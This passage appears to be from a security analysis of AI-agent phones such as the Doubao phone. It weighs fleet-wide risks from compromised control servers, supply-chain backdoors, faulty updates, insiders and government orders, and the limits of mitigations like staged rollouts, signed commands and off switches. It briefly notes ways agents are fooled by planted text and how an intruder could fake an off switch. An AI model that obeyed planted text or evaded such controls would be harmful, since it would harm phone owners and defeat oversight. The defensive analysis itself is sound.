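Far more people use AI chatbots than own phones that an agent can operate. 虎嗅网's *5999元买AI智能体，二代豆包手机值不值？* (2026) puts the Doubao app's monthly users at 382 million. The app's chatbot can't by itself press buttons in other apps.

*“豆包手机”努比亚NaviX Ultra预约量突破36万人* (每日经济新闻, 2026) reports that the consumer Doubao phone, the NaviX Ultra, had 369,000 reservations on the shopping site JD.com by 15 September. Reservations aren't purchases, and 虎嗅网 reports opening sales of more than 100 million yuan, which is roughly 13,000 to 18,000 phones at 5,499 to 7,499 yuan each. In July, a former ByteDance employee quoted on 虎嗅网 put the first production run at 300,000 to 500,000 phones.

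Popa (2026), in *China is rebuilding the smartphone around AI agents*, puts the first batch of the earlier model at 30,000 phones. At most 530,000 phones from the two batches are in use, or about one for every 720 people who use the Doubao app. Many of these phones can't use the agent where their owners would most like to. Hsiao (2026), in *ByteDance's second AI-agent phone drops forced automation for permission*, asked whether apps would let the agent in and answered "mostly not yet".

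These figures cover only Doubao phones, but other assistants, such as Gemini, can also operate some apps. The total could grow quickly, because a maker can add an agent to phones people already own through an update. Counting brands also makes the phones look more independent than they are. Honor developed an agent with Alibaba, according to Popa, and an AI company that supplies several brands could pass the same flaw to all of them.

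### Break-ins at the controls

The closest precedent for an agent fleet seems to be Doublespeed, a startup that runs AI-generated social media accounts from a phone farm, a large set of real phones operated by computers. 404 Media's *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers* describes a break-in that gave a hacker control of more than 1,000 phones. Wilkins's *Hacker Busts Startup Running Huge Web of AI-Generated "Influencers" on Instagram* reports that the hacker could see which phones were in use, what tasks were waiting for them and the links for controlling them.

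404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm* reports that a hacker later got into one of Doublespeed's systems again and tried to make its accounts post memes insulting its investor. The case shows that breaking into a control system can give an attacker access to every phone it controls. But these phones belonged to the company and didn't hold a thousand people's private chats and bank apps. The hacker also got in through ordinary server software, not by fooling an AI.

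Employers and schools use device-management systems to install apps, apply settings and erase lost devices remotely, including phones that people carry around. On 11 March 2026, attackers used one of these systems, Microsoft Intune, to wipe laptops, phones and virtual servers at the medical technology company Stryker (2026). According to Cybersecurity Dive, they erased data from thousands of devices and briefly disabled electronic ordering. An unnamed employee told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that colleagues with Outlook on their personal phones lost the data on those phones too.

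Stryker first said that the attack involved no malware. Its *Customer Updates* (2026) corrected this, saying that investigators had found a malicious file that helped the intruder hide. The intruder still didn't have to infect each phone to wipe it, because a managed phone erases itself when the management system sends the command, even if an intruder issued it.

An intruder who controlled a fleet of agents could do subtler things than wipe phones, such as read chats or send messages in the owners' names, but these attacks would be slower and less reliable than wiping. Erasing a phone takes one command that nearly always works, while Doubao worked slowly in the Tsinghua tests and didn't always finish even simple tasks. An intruder who tried to make a million agents transfer money would probably leave many half-finished attempts for owners and banks to notice.

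### Three failures in five months

Singapore's schools had three separate problems in 2024 with Mobile Guardian, an app that limited what pupils could do on their school tablets and laptops. The Ministry of Education explained each one to parliament in *Mobile Guardian Device Management Application* (2024).

In April, an attacker exploited poor password practices to get into an administrative portal, which led to a leak of personal data. The pupils' devices were unaffected because the portal could not change their settings. In July, an engineer at the company entered a wrong expiry date and the app stopped working. Some devices lost their internet connection and others became unusable. In August, an attacker exploited a different weakness and wiped 13,000 of the schools' devices, about 8% of those used by secondary pupils. About one in six of the wiped devices lost some data, either permanently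 or temporarily.

An independent tester had examined the system in June and found new vulnerabilities, which the company was still fixing. Investigators described the vulnerability behind the August attack as new. Such testing is useful, but it can't show that a control system has no vulnerabilities left.

The ministry sent more than 300 extra engineers and other staff to help restore the devices, or about one person for every 43 devices. At the same ratio, restoring a million phones would take about 23,000 people. Some owners could repair their own phones, as some pupils did, but a maker that sells phones only online would struggle to provide that kind of help.

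A fleet can fail without an attacker, as the July failure showed. In the best-known example, from the same month, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A faulty agent update could be harder to notice. If a new model version were slightly worse at telling contacts apart, every phone would keep working, but more payments and messages would go to the wrong person.

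### Backdoors that come with the phone

An attacker can also get into a phone's software before anyone buys the phone. Google's *PHA Family Highlights* (2019) describes how this happened with Triada, malware that made money from ads. Phone makers sometimes sent their entire system software to an outside company to add a feature such as face unlock. Google believes one such company returned the software with Triada in it.

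Triada also got around a signature permission, the kind that protects input injection on Android. It didn't have the phone makers' cryptographic keys, so it ran its code inside a system app that already had the permission. Allowing only the maker's software to press buttons in other apps therefore gives little protection once somebody has tampered with that software.

A newer case is Keenadu, a backdoor that the security company Kaspersky found built into the system software of several tablet brands. Kaspersky's Securelist report, *Divide and conquer*, says that the backdoor loaded itself into every app on an infected device and gave its operators almost unlimited control. Some owners received it through a system update. One Alldocube model left the factory with clean software, but every later version up to May 2024 contained the backdoor. The infected files that Kaspersky examined all had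 valid digital signatures, probably because the attackers inserted their code before the maker signed the files.

Keenadu's operators used this power mainly for advertising fraud. Kaspersky counted 13,715 users who had encountered the backdoor or one of its modules. Some of them encountered it through ordinary apps, so the number of Kaspersky's customers' tablets with infected system software may be lower.

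Both backdoors are relevant to AI agents because they show that attackers have compromised the channel through which a built-in agent reaches the phone, although phones without an agent are just as exposed to them. An agent would save such attackers some work because it can already navigate apps they have never studied.

### The case for a central maker

The same connections let a maker protect phones in ways their owners couldn't alone. An owner who sees the agent do something odd has only that incident to go on, but a maker whose servers process tasks from half a million phones may see the same strange text in hundreds of tasks and can then filter it out for every phone. The maker can also fix faults in the model, instructions or filter on its servers without anyone installing an update, as ByteDance did during DARKNAVY's research.

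Companies have fixed several of these problems centrally. Phone makers removed Triada with system updates after Google contacted them. Mobile Guardian corrected the wrong expiry date with an online update, and it shut down its servers during the August attack to contain the damage.

Whether a central maker is worth the added risk depends on the chance of losing the whole fleet at once. If the million phones have 100 separate failures a year and a central maker would prevent 90 of them, the benefit and the added risk cancel out when that chance is 90 in a million a year, or about 1 in 11,000. At 1 in 100,000, the average falls from 100 failures a year to 20, while at 1 in 1,000 it rises to 1,010. Nobody knows the real chance for any agent, and the calculation treats a million simultaneous failures as no worse than a million spread over many years.

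A company that can repair a fleet quickly may still not do so. The hacker who broke into Doublespeed said they reported the weakness on 31 October 2025, and they still had access when 404 Media published its report in December. Alldocube kept shipping infected software for one tablet after publicly acknowledging malware, although Kaspersky found no backdoor in the newer versions that Alldocube asked it to check. A remote repair also can't reach a device that no longer starts. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update within an hour and a half, but technicians had to fix many of the crashed computers by hand.

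Spotting attacks centrally also conflicts with privacy. A maker that deletes every screen image after processing, as ByteDance promises, has little to examine when an owner reports a theft a week later. It could log the actions its filter blocked without keeping the images, but the log would help only with attacks the filter had recognised.

### Employees and governments

An employee may already have access to the agent's servers and wouldn't need to break in. In December 2022, ByteDance acknowledged that employees had misused data from another of its products, TikTok, obtaining journalists' data while trying to find out who was leaking company information. Those records covered what people had done in one app. Someone with similar access to an agent's servers might see what owners do in every app the agent uses, and someone who could also send actions might be able to change what the agent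 does in those apps.

After the attack on Stryker, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), advised organisations to give each administrator as few powers as possible. It also advised them to require a second administrator's approval for drastic actions, such as wiping devices, and for changes to apps and scripts. An agent's maker could apply the same rules to the agent's standing instructions and updates, so that one dishonest employee or one stolen password would not be enough to change them.

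Requiring a second employee's signature doesn't protect against a government order to the company itself, because both employees will be carrying it out. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. In 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest optional encryption for cloud storage from British customers after the UK government reportedly ordered it to provide access.

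In 2016, a US court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get past the passcode protection on an attacker's iPhone. Apple objected that the government was forcing it to create a tool it had chosen not to build, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in. An agent's maker would have a weaker objection, because it has already put a program on the phone that can open apps and read what is in them. Encrypted messaging wouldn't protect the owner's messages, since the agent reads them after the phone has decrypted them.

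Some people will welcome an order to copy a person's screens in a kidnapping investigation but fear one from a government that hunts dissidents. The maker is technically able to comply with both. It can also comply if the order is illegal, for example because an official has skipped the court or a gang is threatening an engineer. Deleting screens after use limits how much past data anyone can demand, but the maker can still be ordered to start keeping copies of one person's screens.

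### Limiting what the centre can do

Staged updates work best against accidental errors. The maker sends a new version to a small group first and checks for problems before sending it to everyone. If 1% of a million phones get a bad update and the maker notices in time, 10,000 phones fail instead of all of them. Nubia has announced a similar programme for the Doubao phone, in which volunteers try the newest version early, according to IT之家's *“第二代豆包手机”努比亚NaviX Ultra“内测实验室”计划即将开启* (2026).

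An attacker can wait until the trial period ends. Keenadu's servers sent no harmful modules until about two and a half months after a device was first activated, so a trial of a few weeks would have found nothing. Releasing updates in stages also delays urgent repairs, and a maker that skips the stages in an emergency takes the risk they were meant to avoid.

With signed commands, a phone follows an instruction only if it carries a valid cryptographic signature. This works well for updates, standing instructions and lists of forbidden apps, because they change rarely and staff can sign them on a separate machine that an intruder in the servers can't reach. Taps are harder to protect this way because the servers choose a new one for every screen and would have to sign it immediately, so an intruder who controlled the servers could have harmful taps signed too. The phone would need its own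 check that each action fits what the owner asked for. Keenadu also shows that a signature gives little protection if someone tampers with the software before the maker signs it.

If the model runs on the phone instead of the company's servers, an intruder on those servers can't see screens or choose taps. A government that wanted the screens would have to order a change to the phone's software, because the servers would have no incoming data to copy. However, the phones would still share a model and an update channel, and the maker could no longer see attacks in progress. Models small enough for a phone may also be easier to fool with fixed attack texts, as GUI-Owl was.

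A local off switch lets owners disconnect their phones without waiting for the maker, as they already can with agents that use the accessibility service or ADB. But owners have to notice that something is wrong before they use it, which is unlikely if they are asleep and the phone is locked. For a built-in agent, the switch also has to be outside the agent's program. Otherwise, an intruder who can update the agent can make the switch show "off" while the agent keeps running.
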